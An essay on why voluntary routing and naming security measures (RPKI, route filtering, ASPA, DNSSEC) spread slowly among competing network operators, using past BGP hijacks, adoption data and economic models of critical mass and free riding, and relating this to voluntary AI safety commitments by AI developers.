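# Why voluntary internet security protocols spread slowly among competitors, and what that implies for AI safety commitments

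## How internet routing and naming are secured, and how far the security has spread

The internet consists of roughly 80,000 independently run networks, many owned by competing companies. They rely on two shared systems. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to share information about which internet addresses they can reach. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.com into those addresses. Both date from the 1980s, when the internet was small and its operators mostly knew one another, and neither included a way to check whether a message was true.

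Engineers have since added a check to each. The check for routing is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a system of certificates that shows who holds which addresses, and the check for names is a set of signatures called DNSSEC. Both have been available for well over a decade, and in most places each operator has been free to decide whether to adopt them. Adoption has been slow, much slower for names than for routes, and researchers disagree about whether to blame weak incentives, technical difficulty, the choices of a few large companies or the lack of a legal duty. Their dispute has some bearing on AI safety, because companies that build advanced AI now make voluntary safety promises while competing with each other.

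### How networks exchange routes

Each network has a number and announces one or more blocks of addresses. Engineers write a block as an address followed by a slash and a number, as in 208.65.152.0/22. An address in IPv4, the older and still dominant system, has 32 bits, and the number after the slash is how many of them stay fixed. A /22 therefore leaves ten bits free and covers 2^10 = 1,024 addresses, while a /24 covers 256 and a /25 covers 128. A larger number after the slash means a smaller block, which engineers call a "more specific" route.

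A network announces its block of addresses to its neighbours. Each neighbour adds its own number to the front of the path and passes the announcement on to some of its own neighbours, depending on who pays whom. Within minutes, most of the world's networks have at least one path to the block. No one supervises the process. *How We Measure*, by APNIC Labs (the research arm of APNIC, the address registry for Asia and the Pacific), explains that no network controls the space between networks, and that each learns what it can reach from what the others advertise. By October 2026, the resulting routing table held about 1.08 million IPv4 routes from 79,532 networks, according to a weekly report on RIPE's routing mailing list.

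Two rules then determine where a router sends traffic. If several announced blocks contain the destination, the router uses the most specific one, however long its path and whoever announced it. If several announcements cover exactly the same block, the router applies its owner's policy, which usually considers business relationships first and then prefers the shorter path. Neither rule checks whether the network at the far end of the path holds the addresses. A false announcement that draws traffic to the wrong network, whether by accident or on purpose, is called a route hijack.

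### The YouTube hijack of 2008

In February 2008 Pakistan wanted to block YouTube within its borders. YouTube's website ran on three addresses (208.65.153.238, 208.65.153.251 and 208.65.153.253), and YouTube announced the 1,024-address block that contained them, 208.65.152.0/22. *YouTube Hijacking*, a case study by RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, uses routing data sent to RIPE NCC by networks around the world to reconstruct what happened next.

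At 18:47 UTC on Sunday, 24 February, Pakistan Telecom announced 208.65.153.0/24, the quarter of YouTube's block that contained all three addresses. PCCW Global, one of the companies that connected Pakistan Telecom to the rest of the internet, passed the announcement on. Routers prefer a more specific route, so every router that received the /24 began sending traffic for those addresses towards Pakistan instead of following YouTube's /22. Two minutes later, the false route had reached its widest spread in RIPE NCC's data.

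CircleID, a site on internet infrastructure, blames PCCW for not checking its customer's announcement before passing it on. Networks farther away relied on PCCW to make that check. They received a path that ended at Pakistan Telecom, in the same format as any valid path, and had no authoritative record to compare it with.

YouTube responded after 80 minutes. At 20:07 it announced the same /24 itself, which removed the advantage of the smaller block but left routers to choose between the two routes by policy and path length. That was not enough to switch RIPE NCC's own network, which kept the false path for the time being. The false path and the path to YouTube that it later adopted each ran through four networks, counting both ends. At 20:18 YouTube also announced the two /25 halves of the block. Any router that received those sent its traffic to the right place, but many operators discard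 blocks smaller than a /24 to keep their routing tables manageable. When RIPE NCC checked afterwards, 105 of the networks that supply its data had the /24 and only 21 had the /25.

At 20:51 the false path grew longer by a second copy of Pakistan Telecom's number, and within a minute or so RIPE NCC's network had switched to YouTube. At 21:01 PCCW withdrew the false routes, two hours and fourteen minutes after the start. (The data show which routes each network held. They do not show how many people lost access to the site.)

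YouTube's countermeasures only partly worked, and the hijack ended when a company with no stake in YouTube acted. RIPE NCC said that operators could have stopped the announcement from spreading with properly configured filters. It already ran a registry of routes for use in such filters, while its members were still discussing digital certificates for addresses.

### Signing routes and filtering them

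Those certificates became RPKI. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published the architecture in 2012 and the rule for checking announcements in January 2013. The five regional registries that hand out addresses are at the top of the system and certify who holds which block. The holder can then publish a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), a signed record of which network may announce the block. Most holders let their registry do the technical work. *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (Müller-Brus, Bruder and colleagues, 2025) found about 82% of all ROA files on the five registries' servers.

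A ROA contains three things that matter to a router: a block, the number of the authorised network, and a maximum length, meaning the most specific piece of the block that the network may announce. Software at each participating network downloads the ROAs, verifies the signatures and gives the routers a list of these triples. As NIST's *Validation Results of Unique IPv4 Prefix/Origin Pairs using Global RPKI* sets out (NIST is the US standards agency), every announcement then falls into one of three classes:

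- **Valid:** at least one ROA covers the announced block, names the network at the origin of the path, and allows a block that specific.
- **Invalid:** one or more ROAs cover the block, but none of them matches on both counts.
- **Not found:** no ROA covers the block at all.

The holder of the addresses publishes the ROA, which is called route signing. Checking announcements and dropping the invalid ones is called route filtering, and it is everybody else's job.

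Take the 2008 case again and suppose that YouTube had published a ROA for its /22 with a maximum length of 22. Pakistan Telecom's /24 would have been invalid twice over, with the wrong network at the origin and too small a block. Had PCCW filtered, the announcement would have gone no further than PCCW. Had PCCW passed it on regardless, any filtering network beyond PCCW would have dropped it and so shielded the customers who depended on that network for their routes. But if nobody filtered, the ROA would have sat in a public database while events ran exactly as they did. And if everybody filtered but YouTube had no ROA, the false route would have come out as "not found", which routers accept, because discarding such routes would cut off every network that has yet to sign. (There is a wrinkle here. With the maximum length set at 22, YouTube's own emergency /24 and /25 announcements would have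 been invalid too. An operator who wants that defence has to authorise it beforehand, and a looser ROA helps some attackers.)

The protection a ROA provides therefore depends on which networks filter, and their position matters more than their number. A small network at the edge that filters protects itself and its customers, while a Tier-1 network, one of the few very large networks that reach the whole internet without paying another for transit, keeps false routes from many others. Madory (2024), in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, tracked how far invalid routes spread, using a public collection of routing tables from several hundred observation points. The average invalid route appeared at 82.5 of these points in early 2022 and 62.5 by April 2024, a fall of 24%. Madory acknowledges that the series is noisy because the set of invalid routes keeps changing, but deliberately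 invalid test routes showed a similar decline.

An attack in January 2024 showed more directly that networks check RPKI records. An intruder used a leaked password ("ripeadmin") to log in to Orange España's account at its registry and altered the company's RPKI records so that many of its genuine routes became invalid. Other networks then dropped those routes, and the reach of one that Madory followed fell below 20%.

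### What origin checks miss

Route filtering of this kind checks only the origin, which is the last network on the path. The path is a list of network numbers that any network can forge, so an attacker can pass the check by putting the rightful holder's number at the end and its own in front.

Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) describes a hijack of Amazon addresses on 17 August 2022. The attacker used a British hosting company's network to announce 44.235.216.0/24, an Amazon block that served a cryptocurrency exchange system called Celer Bridge, and put an Amazon network number at the origin. Amazon had signed ROAs for the addresses, but they allowed announcements as small as a /24, so the forged announcement counted as valid. Routers preferred it to Amazon's own announcement of a much larger block because it was more specific. The hijack lasted about two and a half hours and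 cost users roughly $235,000. A tighter maximum length in the ROAs would have made this attack harder, but it would not have ruled out forged origins in general.

Origin checks also miss route leaks, in which a network passes genuine routes, with correct origins, to neighbours that should not have received them. A small company that buys service from two large providers may, through a configuration error, pass all the routes it learns from one to the other. Traffic between the two providers may then flow through the small company's lines and congest them.

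The IETF's first answer was BGPsec, published in 2017, which requires each network along the path to add a signature. Hardly anyone has deployed it. A lighter successor is the Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA). Hurricane Electric describes an ASPA record as a list of the networks that may act as a given network's providers (*Hurricane Electric now supports ASPA for route filtering*, from NANOG, the association of North American network operators). Cloudflare's *ASPA* presents ASPA as a complement to ROAs, which confirm only that a network may announce certain addresses.

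In the Amazon forgery, the false path implied that Amazon had passed its route up to the British host as if the host were its provider. If an ASPA record for that Amazon number had existed and omitted the host, a network that checked it would have rejected the path. The same check catches the leak, in which the route travels up to a provider, down to the small customer, and up again, because the first provider's own record does not list the customer as one of its providers. One analysis that Ipregistry cites estimates that ASPA, if widely adopted, could reduce the number of networks affected by leaks by up to 96%. As with ROAs, one party has to publish the record and another has to act on it. Hurricane Electric, one of the largest transit networks, already builds ASPA into its filters, though the specification was still a draft in November 2026.

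### Signing domain names and validating them

The DNS has a similar weakness. When someone types a web address, the computer queries a resolver, a server that usually belongs to the user's internet provider. To look up example.com, the resolver gets the address of the .com servers from the root servers, the address of example.com's servers from the .com servers, and the site's address from example.com's servers. Under the original 1987 design, the resolver accepts the first reply that matches its query. An attacker who delivers a matching forgery before the real reply arrives can send the user to another machine.

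DNSSEC, which the IETF first specified in 1997 and rewrote in 2005, lets the operator of a domain sign its records. A signature is useful only if the resolver can check that the key belongs to the domain, so the parent domain publishes a signed fingerprint of that key. The root publishes one for .com, and .com publishes one for example.com. Resolvers have the root's key from the start. The fingerprint in the parent is called a secure delegation, and a domain that signs its records without one gains practically nothing, because resolvers can't verify its key from the root.

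The second half of the work, validation, falls to the resolver. It must request the signatures, follow the chain upward and refuse to answer if a link fails. Without validation, a resolver passes on a forged answer for a signed domain just as it would for an unsigned one. Validation cannot protect a domain that lacks a secure delegation, so the resolver accepts unsigned answers for that domain as before. APNIC Labs points out that even when a domain is securely delegated and the resolver validates, most users' devices check nothing themselves, so an attacker between the user and the resolver can still alter the reply.

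### How far each has spread

In routing, some very large providers were filtering on at least part of their traffic before 2020, and APNIC's *RPKI rollout at Hurricane Electric* (2021) counts eight more large providers that began in 2020. By early 2022, about a third of routes had a ROA. By NIST's count, the share of IPv4 routes with a ROA passed half around 1 May 2024, twelve years after the architecture appeared. IPv6, the newer address system, had reached half in late 2023. In spring 2024, the American carrier Zayo began filtering its customers' routes, which by Madory's reckoning left only one Tier-1 network that did not filter.

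Coverage kept rising modestly, to about 54% at the start of 2025, according to a yearly review posted to a RIPE (2025) mailing list, and to almost 60% that December (Müller-Brus and colleagues). It then jumped. APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026), a regular count from a router in Japan, shows that the share of IPv4 routes with a valid ROA rose from 59.4% on 14 February to 66.6% on 20 June. Much of the increase came from China, where coverage went from 4% to 81% between April and July, according to *China Rolls out the ROAs* by the network-monitoring company Kentik.

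These counts are not directly comparable. NIST counts distinct pairs of block and origin network, APNIC's report counts the entries in one router's table, and Hurricane Electric's widely quoted percentage pools IPv4 with IPv6, where signing is more common. The APNIC series is also unreliable at times. Its October 2026 editions moved from 43.5% to 55% within a week, which must be a measurement error, since network operators don't sign or unsign a hundred thousand routes in seven days. *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026), from the commercial data provider IPinfo, reports a share of 70% in October, but its figure for a year earlier was 54%, several points below other counts from about that time. A fair estimate for the second half of 2026 is about two thirds.

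Filtering is harder to measure because it leaves no public record. Researchers infer it by deliberately announcing invalid routes and observing who can still reach them. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that, by APNIC Labs' method, only about a quarter of observation points showed filtering in early 2026. The share was 61.3% in the North American registry's region and 13.2% in APNIC's own.

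ASPA is at an earlier stage but growing quickly. APNIC's yearly count (2026) shows that 87 networks had published a record at the end of 2024 and 556 a year later, which was well under 1% of all networks. *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them* (Zhang, 2026) reports 4,136 on 16 November 2026, or about 5%.

The usual source for DNSSEC adoption is APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), which gives 36% for validation and 7% for secure delegation in 2025. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story* (2026) points out that people quote the first figure as if it were the second. The validation figure mostly reflects what internet providers and public resolvers have switched on for their users, while the delegation figure reflects what domain owners have done. The .com domain holds 159.4 million names, 42% of all domains. Its registry operator,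 Verisign, put signing there at 4.3% in 2023, and a later survey by Whisper Security found 4.7% across 209 million names under .com and the other generic endings. Some national domains are far ahead. About 60% of Dutch names were signed in 2023, as were more than half of Czech, Norwegian and Swedish names.

| What has been adopted | Share | Out of | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid ROA | 66.6% | 1,058,575 IPv4 routes | June 2026 | APNIC |
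| ROA, both address systems | 67.4% | 1,580,470 routes | June 2026 | Hurricane Electric, via Ipregistry |
| Route filtering | 26.6% | APNIC Labs' observation points | February 2026 | APNIC |
| ASPA record | about 5% | roughly 80,000 networks | November 2026 | Zhang |
| DNSSEC validation | 36% | internet users | 2025 | APNIC |
| Secure delegation | 7% | domain names | 2025 | APNIC |
| DNSSEC signing under .com | 4.3% | .com names | 2023 | APNIC Labs |

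### How many lookups and routes have protection

DNSSEC protects a lookup only when the name is signed and the resolver checks the signature. If signed names and validating users were spread evenly, the protected share would be the product of the two rates. The 2025 figures would give 0.36 × 0.07 ≈ 0.025, or about one lookup in forty, even though DNSSEC's best-known adoption figure is above a third.

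Most lookups are for a small number of names, and in 2023 the owners of many of the busiest, including Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, did not sign them. APNIC Labs therefore weighted names by use. It found that just under 3% of queries to Cloudflare's public resolver were for signed names, and about 30% of users were behind validating resolvers at the time. Multiplying the two shares gives an estimate that about 0.9% of lookups were both for signed names and validated.

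The share of queries going to signed names is higher in more recent data. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), which relays Cloudflare's public statistics, puts it at 10.36% in September 2026. Multiplying that by the 36% validation rate would give 3.7%. However, the share had stayed near 8% for more than a year before a sudden rise in August, and TechnologyChecker suspects that part of the rise came from a change in how Cloudflare classifies answers. Cloudflare's figure for queries validated from end to end was 0.54%, which is a stricter measure because few of the machines that send queries to the resolver ask for signatures. The plausible range is therefore about 0.5% to 4%, depending on how much of the chain must be validated, and all of it is far below 36%.

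For routes, the same multiplication errs in the opposite direction and understates what RPKI does. In February 2026, 60.3% of IPv4 routes were signed and 26.6% of observation points showed filtering, which multiply to 16%. But nearly all the Tier-1 networks filter, so a false route for a signed block usually doesn't spread far. Kentik finds that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet. Signed routes also receive a disproportionate share of traffic. In spring 2024, half of the routes had ROAs, and 70.3% of the traffic in Kentik's data was bound for them. Full protection is still uncommon, however. Ipregistry cites a measurement in which 12.3% of networks had it on all their routes and 36.2% did no checking at all.

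### The comparison with AI safety commitments

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer to test, secure, disclose or hold back its models. It is legally binding only if a statute or contract makes it so. Developers make these promises while competing for customers and investment, and a developer that keeps a demanding one may lose ground to a rival that does not. Network operators faced a milder form of the same choice when they decided whether to spend money on RPKI and DNSSEC. The question is whether the factors that slowed those two technologies, and the factors that eventually sped up one of them, also affect AI developers. The answer bears on which safety practices competitors will adopt voluntarily, which will spread only if powerful customers or suppliers insist, and which need a law. Little published work compares the two cases, so the conclusions are largely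 inferences, and they depend on how closely a network that filters routes resembles a company that holds back a model.

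## The view that adoption is slow because others get the benefit

In 2008, a false route from Pakistan Telecom spread and YouTube lost its traffic. PCCW Global was the company best placed to stop it, but a filter would have required money and staff time, and most of the benefit would have gone to YouTube and its viewers. Economists call such an effect on people outside the decision an externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on anything whose benefits are mostly external. Security for a shared network looks like a clear example.

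Some people who work on internet infrastructure agree. Robachevsky (2013), in *Resilience of the Commons*, an essay for the non-profit Internet Society, counted routing security and DNSSEC among collective action problems, in which everyone would gain if everyone acted but early movers pay and gain little. He added that an operator's spending on routing security may help its competitors more than its own customers.

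This explanation covers two problems that people often confuse. A critical-mass problem arises when a measure is worth little until enough others have done their part, so nobody starts. Free riding arises when a measure is worth less once others have adopted it, because their effort already protects those who do nothing, so some companies start but adoption stops too early. The critical-mass problem mainly affects signing routes, while free riding mainly affects filtering them. A remedy for one problem may fail for the other.

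### How a worthwhile technology can fail to start

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) formalizes the critical-mass argument. In its model, each user pays a fixed cost to adopt and receives a benefit that depends on who else has adopted. This benefit never falls as more users adopt (a positive network effect). Users can adopt instantly and lose nothing by waiting, so each waits until the current benefit exceeds the cost. The technology therefore spreads only if users can adopt in some order that leaves each one better off at the moment of joining. If nobody gains by going first, the technology doesn't spread, even when all users would gain by adopting together.

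An example with two airlines makes the trap easier to see. It comes from Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, who studied protection against risks that spread from one company to another. Each airline can pay 185 to screen the bags that it checks in. An airline that does not screen runs a 20% risk of losing 1,000 to a bomb in one of its own bags. It also exposes the other airline to a 10% risk, because passengers change planes and nobody has time to check transferred bags again. (The risks are absurdly high to keep the arithmetic simple.) The expected cost to one airline then depends on what the other does:

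| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not |
|---|---|---|
| This airline screens | 185 | 285 |
| This airline does not | 200 | 280 |

Screening removes the airline's own expected loss of 200, but not the expected loss of 100 from the other airline's unscreened bags. If the other airline screens, paying 185 to avoid 200 makes sense. If it doesn't, screening brings the total to 285, compared with 280 for doing nothing. (The 280 is 200 plus 80% of 100, since a plane can be destroyed only once.) The two stable outcomes are therefore that both airlines screen or that neither does, and each airline would save 95 if both screened instead of neither.

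Each airline wants to screen as long as the other does, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would prefer to do nothing whatever the other did. A small push can therefore be enough. A fine of slightly more than 5 for not screening would eliminate the outcome in which neither airline screens, and no airline would end up paying it. Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that an industry association could organise the switch. Their follow-up, *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther 2007), characterises the smallest group whose adoption would lead everyone else to adopt, and shows that paying this group is the cheapest way to bring about full adoption.

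Computer networks are a harder case than airlines, because one infected machine can infect all the others. With the same risks and losses, an owner with one unprotected neighbour would pay up to 180 for protection. With nine, the figure falls to 200 × 0.9^9, or about 77, and it approaches zero as the network grows.

Ozment and Schechter add that signatures pose their own difficulty, because the recipient of an unsigned message can't tell whether it is forged or comes from a sender who hasn't adopted signing yet. Accepting unsigned messages loses most of the benefit of signatures, and rejecting them cuts off everyone who hasn't adopted signing. They note that DNSSEC avoids this dilemma because the resolver can learn from the parent domain whether to expect a signature. ROAs do much the same for routes. Adopters of either system can therefore still communicate with non-adopters, and only the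 ordinary problem of critical mass remains.

### Signing routes and the wait for critical mass

A stylised example shows how the threshold works. The figures are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose that all networks are alike and that the yearly gain from signing routes is

gain = *a* + *bx* − *c*

where *x* is the share of networks that filter. The term *a* is whatever signing is worth when nobody filters, for instance because a customer asks for it. The term *b* is the extra protection a signer would enjoy if everybody filtered, and *c* is the cost. The product *bx* reflects a point in APNIC's *Securing Indonesia’s Internet* (2025), that signed records offer limited practical protection unless filtering is widespread.

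Suppose *a* is $10,000 a year, *b* is $200,000 and *c* is $90,000. A network that signs loses $80,000 a year if no networks filter and gains $120,000 if they all do. It breaks even when the share of networks that filter is *x* = (*c* − *a*)/*b* = 80/200, or 40%. Below that share no network signs, and above it they all do.

Now suppose a government pays each signer 40. The cost falls to 50, and the threshold falls to 40/200, or 20%. If 30% of networks filter, signing without the subsidy would lose 20 a year, and signing with it gains 20. The subsidy need not last, either. Once filtering passes 40%, the government can withdraw the money and the networks will go on signing. (The straight line in *x* is the simplest choice. Ozment and Schechter prefer a benefit curve that rises quickly and then flattens, which would put the threshold lower.)

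Their paper lists six remedies, most of which change one of these variables. A subsidy lowers *c*. A mandate with fines raises the benefit of adopting, either for everyone or for a chosen group. Bundling the technology with something early adopters want raises *a*, as does designing it to be useful inside a single organisation. The sixth remedy is coordination, in which a group agrees to adopt at the same time and so passes the threshold together.

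Three older security technologies spread to different extents, depending on who had reason to adopt them. SSH, a tool for logging in to distant computers, spread easily. People mostly used it to reach their own organisation's servers, so an organisation that switched got nearly the full benefit whatever outsiders did. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, which secures connections to websites. Merchants complied, but that was not enough to take HTTPS past its adoption threshold. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 certificates for secure web servers, while .com alone had 40 million names. Companies adopted IPsec, which can encrypt any internet traffic, for their private networks, but it spread no further because that use gave outsiders no reason to join.

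Ozment and Schechter wrote mainly about DNSSEC, which they compared to the video rental business. Shops stock tapes if enough people own players, and people buy players if enough shops stock tapes. Similarly, owners of domain names gain from signing when users validate, and users gain from validating when owners sign. Ozment and Schechter expected a combination of American government requirements, software subsidies and bundled products to secure widespread adoption among those who would benefit, though they did not know how fast. Nineteen years later DNSSEC was still far from widespread, especially among domain owners. The interventions may have been too weak to reach the threshold, as the theory allows, or few owners may have stood to benefit in the first place. The forecast is compatible with both explanations, so it is hard to count as a success or a failure.

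### Filtering routes and the temptation to free ride

Filtering works differently, because a network whose providers all drop false routes never sees them. A second stylised formula captures this:

gain = *a*(1 − *x*) − *c*

Here *a* stands for the loss that a network avoids by filtering when no other network does, and *x* is again the share of networks that filter. If *a* is 120 and *c* is 60, the first network to filter gains 60. When a quarter of networks filter, the next one gains 30, and when half do, the next one gains nothing. Adoption therefore rises to 50% and stays there.

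Suppose a network that filters loses nothing to hijacks, while one that doesn't loses 120(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share of networks that filter. At 50% adoption, half the networks pay 60 to filter and the other half lose 60 to hijacks, so the average cost is 60. The average is lowest at 75% adoption, where it is 52.5. It rises back to 60 if every network filters, because the last networks to adopt pay 60 each to block the few false routes that still reach them. In this example, voluntary adoption stops too early, but universal adoption goes too far.

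A payment of 30 to each network that filters would raise the stopping point to 75%. Unlike the subsidy for signing, this payment would have to be permanent, because without it filtering would no longer be worth its yearly cost to some networks, and the share would gradually fall back to 50%.

The structure of the internet makes this behaviour possible for many networks. About 85% of networks have no customers of their own, according to *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira, 2013), and such a network can only choose among the routes that its neighbours pass on. If its providers avoid an attack, so does the network. In the paper's simulations of a different protection, signatures on the whole path, a US Department of Defense network that had not adopted the protection escaped an attack because its provider, Cogent, had adopted it. Real routing data show a similar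 effect for filtering. Invalid routes spread only to a limited extent in Kentik's data, which means that many networks that never check routes are seldom exposed to false ones.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian works out who contributes the effort in such cases. He distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort from systems that are only as reliable as their least careful member. (In a third type, only the best single effort counts, and the incentives are the same as for the sum.) In an example with figures that are not Varian's, one company values a working system at 10 and another values it at 4, effort costs either of them 1 per unit, and the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as effort accumulates.

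If the system's reliability depends on the two companies' total effort, the company that values the system more works until the chance of failure is 10%. Another unit of effort is then worth less than half its cost to the other company, so that company does nothing. A chance of about 7% would be best for them jointly. If reliability depends on the weakest link, meaning whichever company makes less effort, neither has a reason to exceed the other's effort. The company that values the system less sets the level, and the chance of failure is at least 25%, although about 14% would be best for them jointly.

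In Varian's model, the result is worse when the companies act one after the other. If the keener company can publicly commit to doing nothing, the other has to make the effort itself, and it only reduces the chance of failure to 25%. The keener company is still better off, because it has spent nothing. When security depends on the total effort of many identical members, the total they volunteer stays the same as the group grows, while the total that would be best for the group increases, so the gap could be very large with 80,000 networks.

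Filtering seems to be a mixture of these cases. A small network with one provider needs only one good filter upstream. If a network has two providers, though, one careless provider can let in a false route for a more specific block of addresses, which the network's router will prefer. The nearly complete adoption of filtering by Tier-1 networks at least matches Varian's prediction that the parties with the most to gain for each dollar spent make most of the effort.

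The signing and filtering examples also depend on each other, so a modest change in the cost of one can decide whether the other happens at all. With the figures above, half of networks end up filtering. That exceeds the 40% needed for signing to start, so every network signs. If filtering cost 80 instead of 60, only a third of networks would be willing to filter. Signing would then never start, and without signatures there would be nothing to filter.

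### What simulated internets add

Formulas that treat all networks as identical leave out who connects to whom. *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (Chan, Dash and colleagues, 2006) included these connections by simulating adoption on a map of the real internet. It measured a network's security as the share of traffic passing through it that a single attacker elsewhere could not divert. In each round, every network that had not yet adopted did so if adopting would improve its security by more than a fixed cost, expressed in the same units. The rounds continued until no more networks adopted.

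Adoption was nearly all or nothing. In a run that began with the 25 best-connected networks and a design that signs the whole path, the threshold was a cost of 0.023, the amount a network would pay to make another 2.3% of its traffic safe. Slightly below that cost the entire internet adopted, and slightly above it hardly anyone did. The number of networks that joined in the first round varied smoothly with cost, so the sharp change came from later rounds, as each new adopter made adoption more attractive to the rest. Chan and colleagues found a threshold like this in every simulation they ran, whatever they assumed about traffic, attackers or who adopted first, although those assumptions changed the cost at which it occurred.

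This supports the critical-mass argument, with large qualifications. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the cost threshold does not translate into dollars, so nobody can tell whether a real protocol is above or below it. Networks in their model also adopt signing and checking together, which rules out the possibility that many will sign and few will filter. And one result does not fit well with later deployment. Against an attacker who sees only the announcements sent to it, full path signatures could tolerate about ten times the cost that simple origin checks could, yet origin checks have spread and almost nobody has deployed BGPsec.

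One reason, according to Lychev and colleagues, is that a real network has to accept some unsigned routes, or it would lose contact with everyone who has not adopted path signatures. Earlier models, including the one by Chan and colleagues, assumed that a network with path signatures would never accept an unsigned route. The effect of signatures therefore depends on how the network ranks a signed route against an unsigned one that is cheaper or shorter. In an earlier survey of 100 network operators, 10% said they would put security first, 20% would put it second, after cost, and 41% would put it third, after both cost and path length. The rest did not answer.

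Lychev and colleagues then simulated attacks on a map of 39,056 networks. They assumed that origin checks were already in place everywhere, so the attacker had to forge a path by claiming a direct link to the victim. They averaged over every possible pair of attacker and victim and counted the networks that still chose a genuine route. Even with no path signatures at all, at least 60% did, because the forged path was one step longer than the real one and many routers prefer the shorter path. The researchers also calculated the best result that any deployment of path signatures could achieve:

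| Where operators rank security | Share of operators surveyed | Networks with a genuine route, at best | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | about 100% | about 40 points |
| Second, after cost | 20% | 89% | 29 points |
| Third, after cost and path length | 41% | 75% | 15 points |

More realistic deployments produced smaller gains. In one, all 13 Tier-1 networks, the 100 next-largest providers and all their edge customers used signatures. This covered about half of the internet, and the gain was about 24 points if operators ranked security first and much smaller if they didn't. In another, only the Tier-1 networks and their edge customers used signatures, still a fifth of all networks. Those networks gained less than 0.2 points if operators ranked security second or third.

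The researchers call the cause a downgrade. In one example, a web-hosting company has a signed route to a Tier-1 network through a provider it pays. An attacker's forged, unsigned route then arrives through a neighbour that carries the company's traffic for free. The company's router prefers free routes to paid ones, so it drops the signed route and sends its traffic towards the attacker. Tier-1 networks are especially hard to protect because most other networks reach them through paid providers.

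In the signing formula, the benefit from other adopters stays close to zero until nearly everyone has adopted or operators change their priorities. Voluntary adopters would then be unable to reach the critical mass for path signatures. However, the result applies only to path signatures. It assumes universal origin checks, so it cannot explain why networks are slow to sign or filter origins.

### The objection from the success of route signing

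The history of route signing fits this line of argument poorly. Signed routes became the majority in 2024, although few networks were legally required to sign. Signing had also begun to spread when there was almost no filtering to reward it. *Towards a Rigorous Methodology for Measuring Adoption of RPKI Route Validation* (Reuter, Bush and colleagues, 2017) described filtering as negligible at the time, based on what operators told one another, and confirmed only three networks that did it. It also showed that an earlier study, which had found filtering at nine of the 100 largest networks, had probably mistaken ordinary traffic management for security. With *x* close to zero, the signing formula reduces to *a* − *c*, which ought to be negative, yet networks still signed.

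Defenders of this view usually give up the claim about signing and keep the claim about filtering. APNIC explains that operators create ROAs first because the risk is low, the benefits are clear and the tools are mature. If signing costs 8 instead of 90 in the example, a network gains 2 by signing even when nobody filters, and the threshold disappears. The regional registries probably lowered the cost of signing by taking over most of the technical work, which amounts to a subsidy in kind. Filtering had no comparable help. It still lags far behind signing, as one would expect if signing is nearly free and filtering mostly benefits others.

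The reply is reasonable, but it proves less than it seems to. The concerns that APNIC lists about filtering (lost traffic, incomplete checks among customers and old equipment for setting up routes) are operating costs and risks, not free riding. Reuter and colleagues name the lack of economic incentives as a major reason for the low level of filtering, but they add that a network that filters can lose contact with legitimate destinations whose owners have made mistakes in their ROAs. A high *c* and a shrinking *a*(1 − *x*) both produce a low rate of filtering, so we can't tell them apart from the overall rate alone. A better test would compare similar networks whose providers do and don't filter. If free riding matters, networks whose providers already filter should be less likely to filter themselves.

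Regional differences are also hard to explain with the critical-mass account. In February 2026, 92.4% of IPv4 routes in South East Asia had a valid ROA, compared with 31.0% in East Asia. Hijacks can spread across borders, so signers in both regions benefit from much the same filters worldwide. If *x* is roughly equal for both, the gap must come mostly from local differences in *a* and *c*.

The timing doesn't look like a tipping point either. Worldwide, signing rose fairly steadily between early 2022 and early 2026, while the sudden jumps happened within single countries. Indonesia went from 66% to 91% in about three months of 2025, though only a little over a fifth of observation points there showed filtering. China's surge in 2026 came after its national address registry, CNNIC, had committed to improving routing security. These jumps look more like the coordination on Ozment and Schechter's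 list than like thousands of networks separately finding that signing had become worthwhile.

Economists also disagree about how often network effects defeat a better technology, as Ozment and Schechter acknowledge in their review. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed that identical, fully informed companies would always switch to a superior standard, because each could foresee that the others would follow. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found little evidence that network effects cause markets to fail, since property rights, private deals or governments usually lead adopters to take the benefits to others into account. The first argument fits internet routing poorly, because networks differ greatly and keep their policies private. The second is harder to dismiss, because registries that sign on their members' behalf are one such arrangement, and they helped solve the problem of signing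 without changing the incentives to filter.

None of these works concerns AI, but by analogy they suggest that developers will readily adopt safety practices that mainly protect themselves, such as guarding their models against theft, and will spend too little on practices that mainly protect the public. If a practice benefits a company only once its rivals have adopted it too, companies would probably hold off until someone coordinated the start. If a practice also protects companies that do nothing, it would probably spread partway and then stall.

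## The view that adoption is slow because the protocols are hard and risky to run

Operators who put off route filtering often say they fear dropping legitimate traffic, and many engineers believe them. These engineers think networks hold back because a mistake in a security record can cut off their own customers within minutes, while the attacks that a correct record prevents go unnoticed. They don't think networks are waiting for someone else to do the work. If they are right, better tools and safer ways to undo errors would help more than subsidies.

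This account can also explain why about a third of routes still have no Route Origin Authorization (ROA). Free riding explains this poorly, because a network that signs its own routes mainly protects itself.

### Where organisations stop on the way to signing

In *ru-RPKI-ready*, Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025) tried to find where organisations get stuck. They used a five-stage model from Everett Rogers, who studied how innovations spread. In this model, an organisation learns of a technology, forms an opinion of it, plans its use, deploys it, and then decides whether to keep it. Outsiders can't observe opinions, so the researchers studied awareness, planning and deployment. They combined public routing data with ROAs and the registries' ownership records, and consulted six routing security experts at length.

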